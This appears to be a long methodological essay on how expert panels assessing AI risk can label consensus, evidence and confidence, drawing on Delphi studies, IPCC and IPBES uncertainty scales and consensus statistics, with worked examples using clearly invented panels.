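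Suppose that 100 experts rate how vulnerable hospitals are to some risk. If 33 choose 3, 34 choose 4 and 33 choose 5, the median is 4 and every rating is within one point of it. This is consensus under the definition in the captions, but not under those in the supplementary file and the methods section. The researchers explain in the supplementary file that they wanted to avoid reporting "consensus" when experts are evenly split across three points. If 22 choose 3, 55 choose 4 and 23 choose 5, the result meets the supplementary file's definition but not the one in the methods section. Since readers of the charts have only the captions to rely on, it is safest to assume that a mark guarantees only the 90% condition.

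The choice of version also affects how to interpret the gap between the "extremely vulnerable" results, which mostly reached consensus, and the "moderately vulnerable" ones, which mostly did not. On a five-point scale, the median can be 5 only if more than half of the ratings are 5. So every "extremely vulnerable" result meets the supplementary file's 50% condition, while a "moderately vulnerable" result, with a median of 3, may not. If the researchers used that condition, it could account for some of the gap.

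If consensus required only the 90% condition, it was easier to reach in the middle of the scale, because ratings within one point of 3 can be 2, 3 or 4, while ratings within one point of 5 can only be 4 or 5. The experts would then have disagreed more about moderate cases even though the test made consensus easier to reach there, so the gap would be stronger evidence of a real difference. This is probably the better reading, since the results section defines consensus by the 90% condition alone.

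Saeri and colleagues also explain what kind of disagreement remained, which few reports on AI risk do. They think disagreements about vulnerability are mostly about facts, so better data could in principle resolve them, while disagreements about responsibility are mostly about values. For example, interacting AI systems could cause harm that no single system would have caused. Whether the company that rented out the computers is responsible depends on how much blame people assign to indirect causes, which data can't settle. A government might therefore respond to "no consensus" on vulnerability by funding a study, but "no consensus" on responsibility leaves it with a political decision.

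The researchers also published three to five excerpts from the experts' comments on each risk, so readers can see some of the arguments. On discrimination by AI systems, one expert thinks users should bear more responsibility than developers, and compares developers to knife makers, who would make only blunt knives if they were held responsible for stabbings. Another points out that infrastructure providers often control which tools for detecting bias are available, and at what price. The excerpts don't show how many experts held each view. The researchers preferred comments that reflected a pattern across several experts, so an objection that only one person raised was probably less likely to appear.

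### Why severity has no consensus label

Saeri and colleagues set no consensus threshold for severity. Each expert spread 100 points across the levels of harm, because a single rating would have hidden their uncertainty. For example, an expert might put 20 points on "catastrophic", 50 on "severe" and 30 on "substantial". Such an answer has no single number to compare with the median, so the researchers considered the usual thresholds unsuitable and reported averages instead.

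This is a good reason not to use the same test for severity, but the researchers could have measured agreement in other ways. They could have taken each expert's figure for "catastrophic" and reported the range that contains the middle half of the experts, or the number of experts who gave a figure above 10%. Either would fit in one extra column of a table.

The study gives a 95% confidence interval for each average. The interval shows how precisely the study has estimated the average, but a reader could easily mistake it for a measure of agreement. For dangerous capabilities, the average chance of a catastrophe is 21.5% and the interval runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, which doesn't mean that most experts gave answers in that range.

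Suppose that 120 experts rated this risk, the same number as listed it among their areas of expertise, and that half said 1% and half said 42%. The average would be 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18% to 25%, slightly narrower than the real one, but no expert would have given a figure inside that interval. If more experts were divided in the same way, the interval would be even narrower, although they would agree no more than before.

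Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so anyone with the time can work out how the answers were spread, but most readers will only see a summary. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release about the study, reports that "experts judged" 18 of the 24 risks to be more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe. The study's abstract has similar wording, with a footnote explaining that the figures are averages across the panel.

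An average can be above 10% even when most experts gave a lower figure. If nine experts say 2% and one says 90%, the average is 10.8%. Nothing suggests that the real answers were this lopsided, but "the experts' average was above 10%" would have been just as short without implying a majority.

People discussing the results can also use "consensus" more loosely than the study defines it. In TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?*, Andrew Gamino-Cheong, one of the study's many co-authors, describes a "consensus" that the groups most vulnerable to AI risks are also the least responsible for them. The ratings do point that way, since users and other affected people scored high for vulnerability and lower for responsibility. But the experts rated the two separately and never voted on the comparison, so the study's test for consensus could not apply to it. A reader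 who knew the study's definition might wrongly assume that 90% of the experts had backed the claim.

### The nearest things to a three-label scale

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* sorts its findings with phrases that work a little like labels. "Most participants agreed" that companies should disclose breaches of a threshold. The experts "did not agree" on what else companies should do after a breach, and they were "divided" on what role limits on computing power should play. Readers have to guess how the last two phrases differ. "Did not agree" might mean ten different proposals with a few supporters each, and "divided" might mean two large camps.

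*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* avoids this problem by giving percentages. The three highest-ranked measures were sharing reports of safety incidents and security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. In all four areas of risk, more than 60% of the experts agreed with each of them. When the experts chose their preferred combinations of measures, more than 40% included each of the three. The two percentages measure different things, since someone can think that audits work and still prefer to spend the money on something else. If audits were simply labeled "consensus", readers would not know which of the two was meant.

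The Delphi study has the most exact definition, but its only label is "consensus". A result gets no label if 89% of the ratings fall within one point of the median, or if half of the experts choose 1 and half choose 5. A panel that added a "limited agreement" label would have to decide whether to apply it to both results.

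## Keeping agreement apart from evidence and confidence

A statement accepted by 11 of a panel's 12 members gets the same agreement label whether it is supported by 200 good studies or only two. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, avoids this problem by having its authors rate evidence and agreement separately.

### The IPCC's scales

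*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the scheme that the IPCC used for its fifth and sixth assessments. Chapter authors first consider the type of evidence for a finding (such as theory, measurements, computer models or expert judgement) and its amount, quality and consistency. They then rate the evidence "limited", "medium" or "robust". Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research give consistent results.

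Next they rate agreement as "low", "medium" or "high", and Mastrandrea and colleagues attach no percentages to these words. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, its earlier guidance defined agreement as the level of concurrence in the literature, so the rating is the authors' judgment of how far researchers in general agree, not the result of a vote among themselves. Suppose all 12 members of the invented panel think security researchers are evenly split over whether AI could cause a large blackout. The panel is unanimous about the state of the field, but the IPCC's rating for the blackout statement would be "low agreement".

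Three ratings for evidence and three for agreement give nine combinations. From these the authors work out how confident they are in the finding, on a scale of "very low", "low", "medium", "high" and "very high". Confidence should rise with both evidence and agreement, but no table converts each combination into a level, and two teams could look at "medium evidence, high agreement" and reasonably choose different ones. The authors can also skip this step when they have too little to go on:

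- With high agreement and robust evidence, they give a level of confidence or a probability.
- With high agreement or robust evidence, but not both, they do the same if they can. Otherwise they print the ratings themselves, such as "robust evidence, medium agreement".
- With low agreement and limited evidence, they print only the ratings.

These rules cover six of the nine combinations. For the other three, such as medium evidence with medium agreement, the authors have to use their judgement.

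The IPCC has a separate scale of likelihood, for findings that the authors can express as a probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Some of the ranges fall within others, so a "very likely" event is also "likely". Authors can add a few more terms, including "more likely than not" for anything above 50%. If authors know enough to give an exact range, such as 90–95%, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that they state it.

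Confidence and likelihood are easy to mix up. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and anyone can be very confident in that figure. Someone who gives an unfamiliar company a 50% chance of going bankrupt this year may have no idea. IPCC authors are therefore not supposed to write "about as likely as not" when they mean they don't know. They should normally have high or very high confidence in a finding before they give a likelihood.

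### An AI statement on the grid

The blackout statement makes two claims: that an AI system can attack a power grid successfully, and that such an attack would cut off electricity to at least 100,000 people for a day. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to rate an effect separately from its cause, so the panel should split the statement. (All the evidence in this example is invented.)

For the attack, the panel finds five tests in which AI systems took control of a simulated grid without human help. Developers ran four of the tests themselves, and nobody has seen an AI system take control of a real grid. But almost every security researcher who has written about the subject thinks a real attack would work. The panel rates the claim "limited evidence, high agreement".

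The panel finds 60 good studies of past grid failures, which are consistent about how long each kind of repair takes. But researchers disagree about whether an AI system would only switch equipment off or would destroy transformers. The panel therefore rates its claim about the length of the blackout "robust evidence, low agreement".

The panel might have medium confidence in the claim about the attack and low confidence in the one about the blackout. Neither is high enough for a likelihood, so "more likely than not" has to go, and the panel publishes this:

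"AI systems could take control of a power grid without human help (limited evidence, high agreement). If they did, at least 100,000 people could lose electricity for a day or longer (robust evidence, low agreement)."

This is more useful to the energy ministry than "Consensus (9 accept, 2 reject, 1 abstains)". The ministry can see that it should pay for independent tests of AI attacks, because nearly everyone expects the same result but few people have checked. It can also see that another study of repair times would waste money, and that it should instead find out why researchers expect different kinds of damage.

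But the ministry needs to know how likely a blackout is to decide how much to spend on backup power, and it now has only two statements that say "could". A strict rule against giving probabilities without high confidence would remove most of the numbers from reports on AI risk, probably including Saeri and colleagues' average of 21.5% for a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities. An AI panel should probably relax the rule and print the probability with its confidence level, as in "more likely than not (low confidence)". Mastrandrea and colleagues seem to allow this, since they let authors omit the level of confidence only if it is high or very high.

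### The four boxes of IPBES

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) does for nature roughly what the IPCC does for the climate. In its guide for authors, IPBES reduces the nine combinations to four and names each one. The last column of this table is an interpretation and does not come from the guide.

| Term | Evidence | Agreement | What a decision-maker can take from it |
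|---|---|---|---|
| Well established | Much | High | It is reasonable to act on the finding, and new research will probably not overturn it soon |
| Established but incomplete | Limited | Good | Experts lean one way, but a few new studies could change their minds, so begin with measures that are easy to reverse |
| Unresolved | Much | Low | Find out why the existing studies conflict before paying for more of them |
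| Inconclusive | Little or none | Little | Nobody knows yet, so the decision depends mainly on how bad the possible outcomes are |

IPBES used three of these terms for findings about bees in its report on pollinators. It labelled the worldwide growth in the number of managed honey bee hives "well established", and the decline of many wild bees and butterflies in north-west Europe and North America "established but incomplete". It labelled the question of whether managed honey bees have changed how often pollinators visit native plants "unresolved". If IPBES had written only "experts agree" beside the first two findings, an agriculture minister would not have known that the evidence was much more complete for the growth in hives than for the decline of wild bees.

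The four terms are less detailed than the IPCC's nine combinations, but a reader can infer the levels of evidence and agreement from them. "Established but incomplete" always means limited evidence and good agreement. "Medium confidence" in an IPCC report could mean medium evidence with medium agreement, or limited evidence with high agreement, and a reader who sees only the confidence level can't tell which.

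IPBES confusingly uses "virtually certain" on both its confidence and likelihood scales. Authors can upgrade a "well established" finding to "virtually certain" if the data are very robust and almost nobody disagrees. On the likelihood scale, the phrase means a probability above 99%, yet IPBES tells readers not to interpret the confidence terms as probabilities. An AI panel should use different words on each of its scales.

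IPBES also advises authors to avoid "unresolved" and "established but incomplete" where possible, by rewording findings in terms of what people already know. This can make a finding more precise. For example, the invented panel could replace a claim about real grids that is not well established with one that is: "AI systems have taken control of simulated grids in five tests". However, the ministry is worried about real grids. If a panel rewords every finding until it qualifies for the best label, the report will look more certain than the field is and may omit the most important questions.

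### High agreement on limited evidence

For AI risk, the combination of high agreement and limited evidence probably matters most. A panel that publishes only agreement labels would give a finding of this kind the same "consensus" label as one backed by decades of research.

Experts can have good reasons to agree even when there are few studies. Sometimes the theory is strong enough by itself. For example, we don't need a large trial to know that an AI system with access to a company's passwords could misuse them. But experts may also agree because they have all read the same two papers, or because the people who study a risk are mostly those who already believed in it.

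Unanimous panels can have very different amounts of evidence behind them. Suppose that a statement is as likely to be true as false before any research, and that any one study has an 80% chance of pointing to the right answer. If all 12 panel members accept the statement because they read the same study, there is an 80% chance that it is true. If they accept it because each read a different, independent study, each study multiplies the odds by 4, and the odds in favour reach about 17 million to 1. Real studies are never fully independent, so the second figure is far too high for any real panel, but the gap is large enough that readers need to know how much separate evidence the members had.

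Even if all 40 members of the UN panel accept its findings on overlooked cybersecurity practices and on agents that adopt their own goals, the two findings have to be checked differently. An investigator can check the first by looking at how a company set up its systems. The second depends on experiments and on how far their results apply to other models. If the panel thought the evidence for one finding was weaker, it could show this with a short label such as "consensus, limited evidence".

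Evidence about AI also goes out of date much faster than evidence about the physics of the atmosphere. A panel should rate the evidence for a statement about current AI as "robust" only if most of that evidence comes from tests of current AI.

### What went wrong in practice

The IPCC wrote its 2010 guidance partly in response to an independent review that it and the UN Secretary-General had requested. In *Climate change assessments*, the InterAcademy Council (2010) found that the three working groups behind the IPCC's 2007 report had relied on different scales. The physical science group mostly gave likelihoods, the climate impacts group mostly gave levels of confidence, and the group on reducing emissions gave only ratings of evidence and agreement. This made the report's three parts hard for governments to compare.

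The reviewers also found statements that were rated "high confidence" despite weak evidence. One was that some African countries could lose up to half of their yields from rain-fed agriculture by 2020. At the time, the IPCC defined "high confidence" as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, but this statement was based on a small number of unpublished studies. The InterAcademy Council concluded that ratings of evidence and agreement would have made the weak basis clear.

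Some of the findings were also too vague to deserve any rating. The IPCC had high confidence that health risks from heatwaves would increase in Central and Eastern Europe, but it did not say when or under what conditions. Such a prediction is almost bound to come true under some circumstances. An AI panel would make the same mistake if it reported "high confidence" that AI will make cyberattacks worse.

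In its reply, the IPCC made evidence and agreement the basis of every key finding in all three working groups. It removed the numbers from the confidence scale so that readers would not take "high confidence" to mean an 80% chance. It also required authors to include a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter explaining how they reached each rating.

These changes helped, but evidence and agreement terms have since almost disappeared from the summaries for policymakers, the part of the IPCC's reports that most people read. The summary of the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming had none. In the summaries of the 2019 reports on land and on the oceans, such terms made up only 1.5% and 0.5% of the uncertainty terms, and nearly all the rest were confidence levels. Evidence and agreement ratings were still common in the chapters, so readers could look them up there.

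In interviews, authors said the summaries of the two 2019 reports contain so few uncertain findings because space is short and governments ask why they should read about things that scientists aren't sure of. Mastrandrea and colleagues had encouraged this to some extent by telling authors to reserve low-confidence findings for areas of major concern. A panel on AI risk would need a looser rule, because many of its most important findings will be uncertain.

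The authors also understood the scales in different ways. Most treated the grid as a conversion table, in which "medium evidence, medium agreement" becomes "medium confidence". Two thought that authors who assign a confidence level are vouching for the finding themselves, not just describing the literature. One author thought that "very confident" and "very likely" meant much the same thing in practice. Several blamed a lack of time, and some added the terms only after writing most of the text. A panel could prevent some of this by agreeing on its conversion rules at the start and publishing them.

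O'Reilly (2022), in *Uncertainty*, has a more basic objection. Every key finding in an IPCC report needs a rating, so research that is hard to rate tends not to become a key finding. O'Reilly gives the examples of small anthropological studies and Indigenous knowledge, which may be essential for understanding how people can cope with climate change. (Governments also argue about the ratings when they approve each summary.)

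The same could happen to some of the best information about AI. Suppose a researcher spends a year in one hospital and describes in detail how the doctors gradually stopped checking an AI system's diagnoses. Because this is a single study of one hospital, a panel would have to rate the evidence "limited" and might leave the finding out of the summary. But the 2010 guidance does not require authors to omit a finding because the evidence is limited. The panel could include it with that rating and add a sentence on why it is still worth knowing.

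### Can a panel rate agreement and evidence separately?

A group of researchers who had worked on IPCC reports proposed dropping the confidence scale and merging evidence and agreement into five levels of "scientific understanding". This would be simpler, and there is a good argument that the evidence and agreement ratings overlap so much that it makes little sense to separate them.

IPCC authors have to consider how consistent the evidence is. If half of the studies on a question find one thing and half find the opposite, researchers will probably disagree as well, and the same conflict then lowers the ratings for both evidence and agreement. IPBES blurs the difference between the two even more by calling a finding "unresolved" when several independent studies reach different conclusions. That definition describes agreement among studies, which is part of the evidence, rather than agreement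 among people.

But the two don't always go together. If companies ran ten surveys of their own customers, and in each one most said an AI assistant had made them more productive, the surveys would be consistent, but economists might disagree about whether to believe any of them. Researchers who have tried a new model for an afternoon may also all agree that it can write convincing phishing emails, long before anyone publishes a proper study.

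A panel on AI risk can separate agreement from evidence more cleanly than the IPCC does. IPCC authors read the same literature to judge both how far a whole field agrees and how good the evidence is. If a panel uses "agreement" to mean how many of its own members accept a statement, it can count them and rate the studies separately.

Members who believe a statement will tend to rate the evidence for it more generously. The panel could reduce this bias by asking a few people who didn't vote on the statement to rate the evidence, or by having every member list the studies that persuaded them. If 12 members list the same two studies, readers can see how much evidence there is without a rating.

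### Proposals for AI

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of confidence to a single AI system. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The paper's safety case is that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it can't give attackers much help.

Barrett and colleagues separate a claim from confidence in the argument for it. They give the example of a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day. If the forecaster's predictions of sunshine are right 19 times out of 20, people can be 95% confident in the claim that the day will be sunny. Unlike the IPCC since 2010, they treat confidence as a probability, so they can calculate with it.

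Barrett and colleagues looked at a small part of a safety case with seven components, all of which have to hold. If the components are independent, a developer has to be about 99.3% confident in each to be 95% confident in the whole, because 0.993^7 is about 0.95. If the developer were only 90% confident in each, confidence in the whole would fall to 48%. A complete safety case has many more components, and with 100 of them at 99.3% each, confidence in the whole would be only about 50%. They expect that developers would find it very hard to reach 99.3% for claims about the future, although several separate arguments for the same claim might help.

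When a confidence scale uses only words, readers can't multiply "high confidence" by "high confidence", so they may assume that seven high-confidence findings add up to a high-confidence conclusion. A panel whose conclusion depends on a chain of findings should rate the conclusion separately, and expect to be less confident in it than in any single finding.

Barrett and colleagues tried a Delphi study using language models in place of experts to estimate the probabilities of individual components. This is cheap, and anyone can rerun it to check the result. But it also makes the problem of high agreement on limited evidence extreme, because language models learn from much of the same text. When several of them agree, they may be repeating one source.

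Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, takes the IPCC as a model for the whole field. Writing before the UN set up its panel, Bommasani argues that the *International AI Safety Report* is good at collecting evidence, but that no institution helps AI researchers reach a consensus about what it means. NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference with more than 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024, could try a permanent working group, a special category for papers that help build consensus, and public debates, with surveys before and after the conference to see how far researchers agree.

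Bommasani defines scientific consensus as general agreement among experts "based on the accumulation of rigorous evidence over time". By this definition, experts who all agree because of two studies don't have a scientific consensus. But the surveys would measure only agreement, and Bommasani doesn't propose that NeurIPS adopt the IPCC's separate ratings. Without a rating of the evidence, nobody could tell from a survey result whether the experts had reached a scientific consensus. NeurIPS could fix this by adding a second question to each item, such as "How strong is the published evidence for this?"

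One of the topics Bommasani suggests shows why it would help to ask researchers about the evidence as well as their agreement. A US executive order under President Biden required developers to report safety-test results for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some researchers think thresholds like this are useful, others consider them a poor guide to risk, and others would use them only alongside better measures, so a survey would presumably show low agreement. If most researchers also rated the evidence as limited, the sensible next step would be to study whether models above the threshold are more dangerous. If they rated it as robust, they would probably be disagreeing about values, such as how much paperwork a company should have to do.

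Bommasani rejects the common objection that AI researchers disagree too much to reach any consensus, arguing that climate scientists disagreed vehemently too and that people with opposing views can often agree on how to find out who is right. For example, experts broadly agree that they should judge the danger of releasing a model openly by its "marginal" risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do without it. They still disagree about how large that risk is. Agreeing on the measure is real progress, but a panel should label it carefully. "Consensus on the risks of open models" would wrongly suggest that the experts also agree on the size of the risk.

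Bommasani also acknowledges that seeking consensus has a drawback. IPCC authors find it easiest to agree on the outcomes they expect, so they may play down more extreme ones, and AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. Separate ratings could help a panel keep these risks in its report, because it could honestly label a possible catastrophe "limited evidence, low agreement".

### How readers understand the words

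Readers can misinterpret a scale even when a report defines it. The InterAcademy Council cites work by Budescu and colleagues (2009), among others, on how people understand terms such as "likely" and "very unlikely". People interpret the same term differently, and when they see the words without numbers, they may underestimate the chance of probable events and overestimate the chance of improbable ones. If an AI panel uses "very unlikely" to mean less than 10%, some readers could think it means 20% or 30%.

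According to Mastrandrea and colleagues, readers may also interpret a likelihood word differently depending on the size of the possible harm. This is a particular problem for AI risk, where the possible harms range from a bad translation to millions of deaths. On the IPCC's scale, a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe counts as "unlikely". A minister might find that word reassuring, but hardly anyone would board a plane with the same chance of crashing. The InterAcademy Council recommended defining likelihood terms with numbers as well as words, and an AI panel could go further by printing the number every time it uses a term.

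Without a label, readers have to guess from a finding's wording how sure the experts are, and they seem to be bad at this. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) uses 8,094 statements from the IPCC's sixth assessment, each labelled with its level of confidence. It also reports an earlier experiment in which three college-educated people who were not climate experts read 300 of the statements without the labels and guessed whether the confidence level of each was "low", "medium", "high" or "very high". They were right 36.2% of the time, while random guessing would give 25%. Three people are a very small sample, but the result suggests that "AI could cause X" and "AI is likely to cause Y" won't tell most readers which claim has more support.

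Lacombe and colleagues gave language models the same task. The best model without web search was right 48.7% of the time. Most of the models overestimated scientists' confidence, especially for statements with low or medium confidence. With web search, the best score rose to 89.3%, perhaps because the models could find the IPCC's own reports. People who ask a chatbot how sure experts are about a risk could therefore get an overconfident answer if it hasn't found the original label. The IPCC puts each label in brackets at the end of the sentence it applies to. AI panels would do well to copy this, because anyone who quotes the whole sentence will also quote the label.

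## Rules that turn ratings into labels

*Use of Delphi in health sciences research* (2023) notes that "consensus" can mean that panel members agree with a statement or that they agree with each other. A threshold rule tests for agreement with the statement by counting how many members accept it. A dispersion rule tests for agreement among members by measuring how closely their ratings cluster, whether at one end of the scale or in the middle.

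The invented panel of 12, here called panel A, rates the blackout statement on a five-point scale, where 1 means "strongly disagree", 3 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 5 means "strongly agree". Ratings of 4 and 5 count as accepting the statement. The members give one 1, two 3s, seven 4s and two 5s.

### Counting the members who accept

If *a* members accept a statement out of the *n* who took a position, a threshold rule gives it the label "consensus" when

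a / n ≥ t

where *t* is the threshold. For panel A, 9/12 is 75%, so the statement reaches consensus if the threshold is 75% and misses it if the threshold is 80%.

The panel also has to decide whether to count neutral ratings in the total. Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024) counted "neither agree nor disagree" responses in their Delphi study for *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, a checklist for reporting consensus methods in medicine. Under that rule, panel A's share is nine out of twelve, or 75%. If the panel treats its two 3s as abstentions, the share rises to nine out of ten, or 90%.

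A threshold such as "75%" is incomplete unless the report also states which ratings count as accepting. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reviewed 287 Delphi studies from 2018 to 2021. In 45% of them, the researchers added up two neighbouring points on the scale, as panel A does with 4 and 5. In 14% they counted a single point, and in 12% readers couldn't tell which points counted. If only 5s counted, panel A's share would be 17%.

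The length of the rating scale may also affect the label. Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment in which Lange and colleagues applied the same 75% threshold to scales of three, five and nine points. The five-point scale produced the least consensus and the nine-point scale the most. The number of points that counted as agreement also varied, so length alone may not explain the result. Still, a panel that changes its scale from one year to the next can't safely compare its labels between those years.

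A simple threshold rule also treats neutral members and opponents alike. Panel A has two neutral members and one who strongly disagrees. If all three strongly disagreed, the share of acceptances would still be 75%. Some medical researchers use a "70/15" rule to deal with this, according to *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* (2024), a guide to the ACCORD checklist. The rule requires at least 70% of members to accept an item and fewer than 15% to reject it. Panel A passes because only 8% of its members reject the statement, but it would fail with three opponents because 25% would then reject it.

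### Measuring how closely the ratings cluster

The most familiar dispersion rule uses the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the ratings:

IQR = Q3 − Q1

To find it, put the ratings in order and cut the list in half. Q1 is the median of the lower half and Q3 is the median of the upper half. Panel A's lower half is 1, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, so Q1 is 3.5. Its upper half is 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, so Q3 is 4, and the interquartile range is 0.5. On a five-point scale, researchers often accept a range of 1 or less as consensus, so panel A passes easily. (Many spreadsheet programs find quartiles by a slightly different method and would give 0.25. This rarely changes the label, but a panel should say which method it used.)

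The interquartile range can hide firm dissent because it leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the ratings. If ten members choose 5 and two choose 1, the range is 0, the same as if all 12 had chosen 5. The range is also sensitive to panel size. Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015), in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, compared nine measures of consensus in simulated Delphi studies with 6 to 50 experts. On a scale from 0 (no dependence) to 1 (full dependence), the interquartile range scored highest for dependence on the number of experts, at 0.396, and the next highest score was 0.130. So panels of 12 and 40 that use the same cut-off may not be applying the same standard.

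Another approach is to count how many ratings lie on or near the median, *m*. In symbols, the strictest version of Saeri and colleagues' test is:

- at least 90% of ratings satisfy |x − m| ≤ 1
- more than 60% of ratings satisfy x = m

Panel A has a median of 4. Eleven of its 12 ratings (92%) lie within one point of the median, so it meets the first condition. Only seven ratings (58%) are exactly 4, so it fails the second and gets no label. It would pass if one of the two members who chose 5 had chosen 4 instead. A panel mainly interested in how much support a statement has would probably not want a rule under which weaker support can earn a better label.

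A coefficient of agreement uses every rating and produces a score. William Tastle and Mark Wierman proposed this one in 2007:

Cns = 1 + Σ pᵢ × log₂(1 − |xᵢ − μ| / d)

Here xᵢ is a point on the scale, pᵢ is the share of members who chose it, μ is the mean rating and d is the width of the scale (5 − 1 = 4). The score is 1 if everyone chooses the same point, and 0 if half choose 1 and half choose 5. Ratings far from the mean lower the score much more than ratings close to it.

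Panel A's mean is 3.75. Its seven 4s reduce the score by 0.05, the two 3s by 0.05, the two 5s by 0.09, and the single 1 by 0.14, leaving 0.67. A panel with eleven 5s and one 1 would score only 0.59, although 92% of its members accept the statement, because the one dissenting rating is so far from the others. That rating would not affect the interquartile range.

However, few readers know whether 0.67 is high, and there is no natural threshold for consensus. The formula also treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, but members may not use the scale that way. The coefficient is probably most useful to the panel's staff, who could sort a few hundred statements by score to find those that need more discussion.

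### A divided panel and an unsure one

Two more panels show why the kind of rule the organisers choose matters. Panel B gives the blackout statement five 1s, one 2, one 4 and five 5s. All 12 members of panel C rate it 3.

| | Panel A | Panel B | Panel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who accept (4 or 5) | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Mean | 3.75 | 3 | 3 |
| Median | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Interquartile range | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
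| Within one point of the median | 92% | 17% | 100% |
| Exactly on the median | 58% | 0% | 100% |
| Tastle and Wierman's coefficient | 0.67 | 0.10 | 1 |

Neither B nor C reaches consensus under a 75% threshold rule. If the report gives only "no consensus", the energy ministry can't tell a panel split into two camps from one in which everyone is neutral. The average rating doesn't help, since it is 3 for both.

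Every dispersion rule in the table separates the two panels, but gives panel C full consensus. Panel C's members do agree with each other, but a minister who reads "Consensus" beside the blackout statement will assume that the panel accepts it, when no member does. A panel that uses a dispersion rule therefore has to say where the ratings cluster, for example "Consensus: neither agree nor disagree".

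Panel C's ratings are also hard to interpret. Its members may all have studied the question and think the arguments on each side are about equally strong, which would be worth knowing. Or they may have had no idea and picked the middle of the scale to move on. Schifano and Niederberger warn that a Delphi study can end in a consensus of "collective ignorance" if experts use the middle category to avoid taking a position. They suggest offering a separate answer such as "don't know", but only 20% of the studies they reviewed reported offering one.

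*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* offered both "neither agree nor disagree" and "don't know" as answers, and experts used them differently. The statement that thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers got the most "neither agree nor disagree" answers (32.2%). The idea of having at least two levels of threshold for the computing power used in training got the most "don't know" answers (13.7%). Without a "don't know" option, many of the experts who chose it would probably have chosen "neither agree nor disagree".

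### Testing for agreement and disagreement separately

The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, which medical researchers use to judge whether a treatment suits a type of patient, combines both kinds of rule. Panel members rate each treatment from 1 to 9, where 1 to 3 means "inappropriate", 4 to 6 "uncertain" and 7 to 9 "appropriate". The median indicates the panel's overall judgment, and two further tests measure how much its members agree.

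The method's standard panel of nine is in agreement if no more than two ratings fall outside the third of the scale that contains the median, and in disagreement if at least three ratings fall in the bottom third and at least three in the top third. Researchers with panels of other sizes often turn these tests into percentages. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* quotes one study that required 80% of ratings to fall in the same third as the median. Another declared disagreement if more than a third of the ratings fell in the opposite third.

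A panel can fail the tests for both agreement and disagreement. Stretching the five-point ratings onto the nine-point scale turns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Panel A's median is then 7, and 75% of its ratings are in the top third, just short of the 80% needed for agreement. Only one rating is in the bottom third, so there is no disagreement either. This seems a fair description of panel A, which leans clearly towards the statement but has a few members with doubts and no opposing camp.

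The percentage version of the disagreement test fails on Panel B. The panel's median is 5, which is in the middle third of the scale, and that third has no opposite third. Read literally, the test finds no disagreement, even though the panel is almost as divided as it could be. The original version avoids this problem by counting the ratings at both ends of the scale, and a panel on AI risk should do the same.

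In the study with the "opposite third" test, the researchers labelled a treatment "uncertain" if its median fell in the middle of the scale or if the panel disagreed. Panels B and C would both get that label, so readers couldn't tell division from doubt, even though the researchers had tested for the difference. An AI panel could easily copy this weakness by accident. If it ran these tests, it could print the result after the label, as in "limited agreement: panel divided".

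### How high to set the threshold

There is no standard threshold for consensus, although 75% is common. In *Defining consensus*, Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014) reviewed a random sample of 100 Delphi studies from 2000 to 2009. Researchers set out to assess consensus in 98 of them but defined it in only 72. The most common definition was a percentage of members in agreement, which 25 studies used, and the median threshold was 75%.

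Niederberger and Spranger (2020), in *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, summarised 12 earlier reviews of Delphi studies and found significant weaknesses in how researchers reported them. Some definitions of consensus don't depend on how many members agree. Shore, Lefebvre and colleagues (2015), in *Designing a Standardized Laparoscopy Curriculum for Gynecology Residents*, required a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.80 for consensus (alpha measures how consistent a set of ratings is). This gave one figure for a whole round, so it couldn't show which items the experts agreed on.

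Percentages seem to have become more popular since then. Of the newer studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, 81% used a percentage. The median threshold was again 75%, with a range of 40% to 100%. Most thresholds were 70% (87 studies), 75% (49) or 80% (67). They excluded studies that didn't define consensus, so their review can't show whether definitions have become more common.

Some panels now choose a threshold because it is the median used in earlier studies. *Global expert consensus on the importance of secondary stroke prevention* (2026) cites the finding that 75% was the median threshold and adopts 75% "accordingly". But Diamond and colleagues were describing what researchers did, and their paper criticised how poorly they did it. The stroke panel also counted members towards the 75% only if they agreed with both the statement and the evidence for it. This is a high standard,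 but if a statement fails, the label doesn't show whether members doubted the claim or only the studies behind it.

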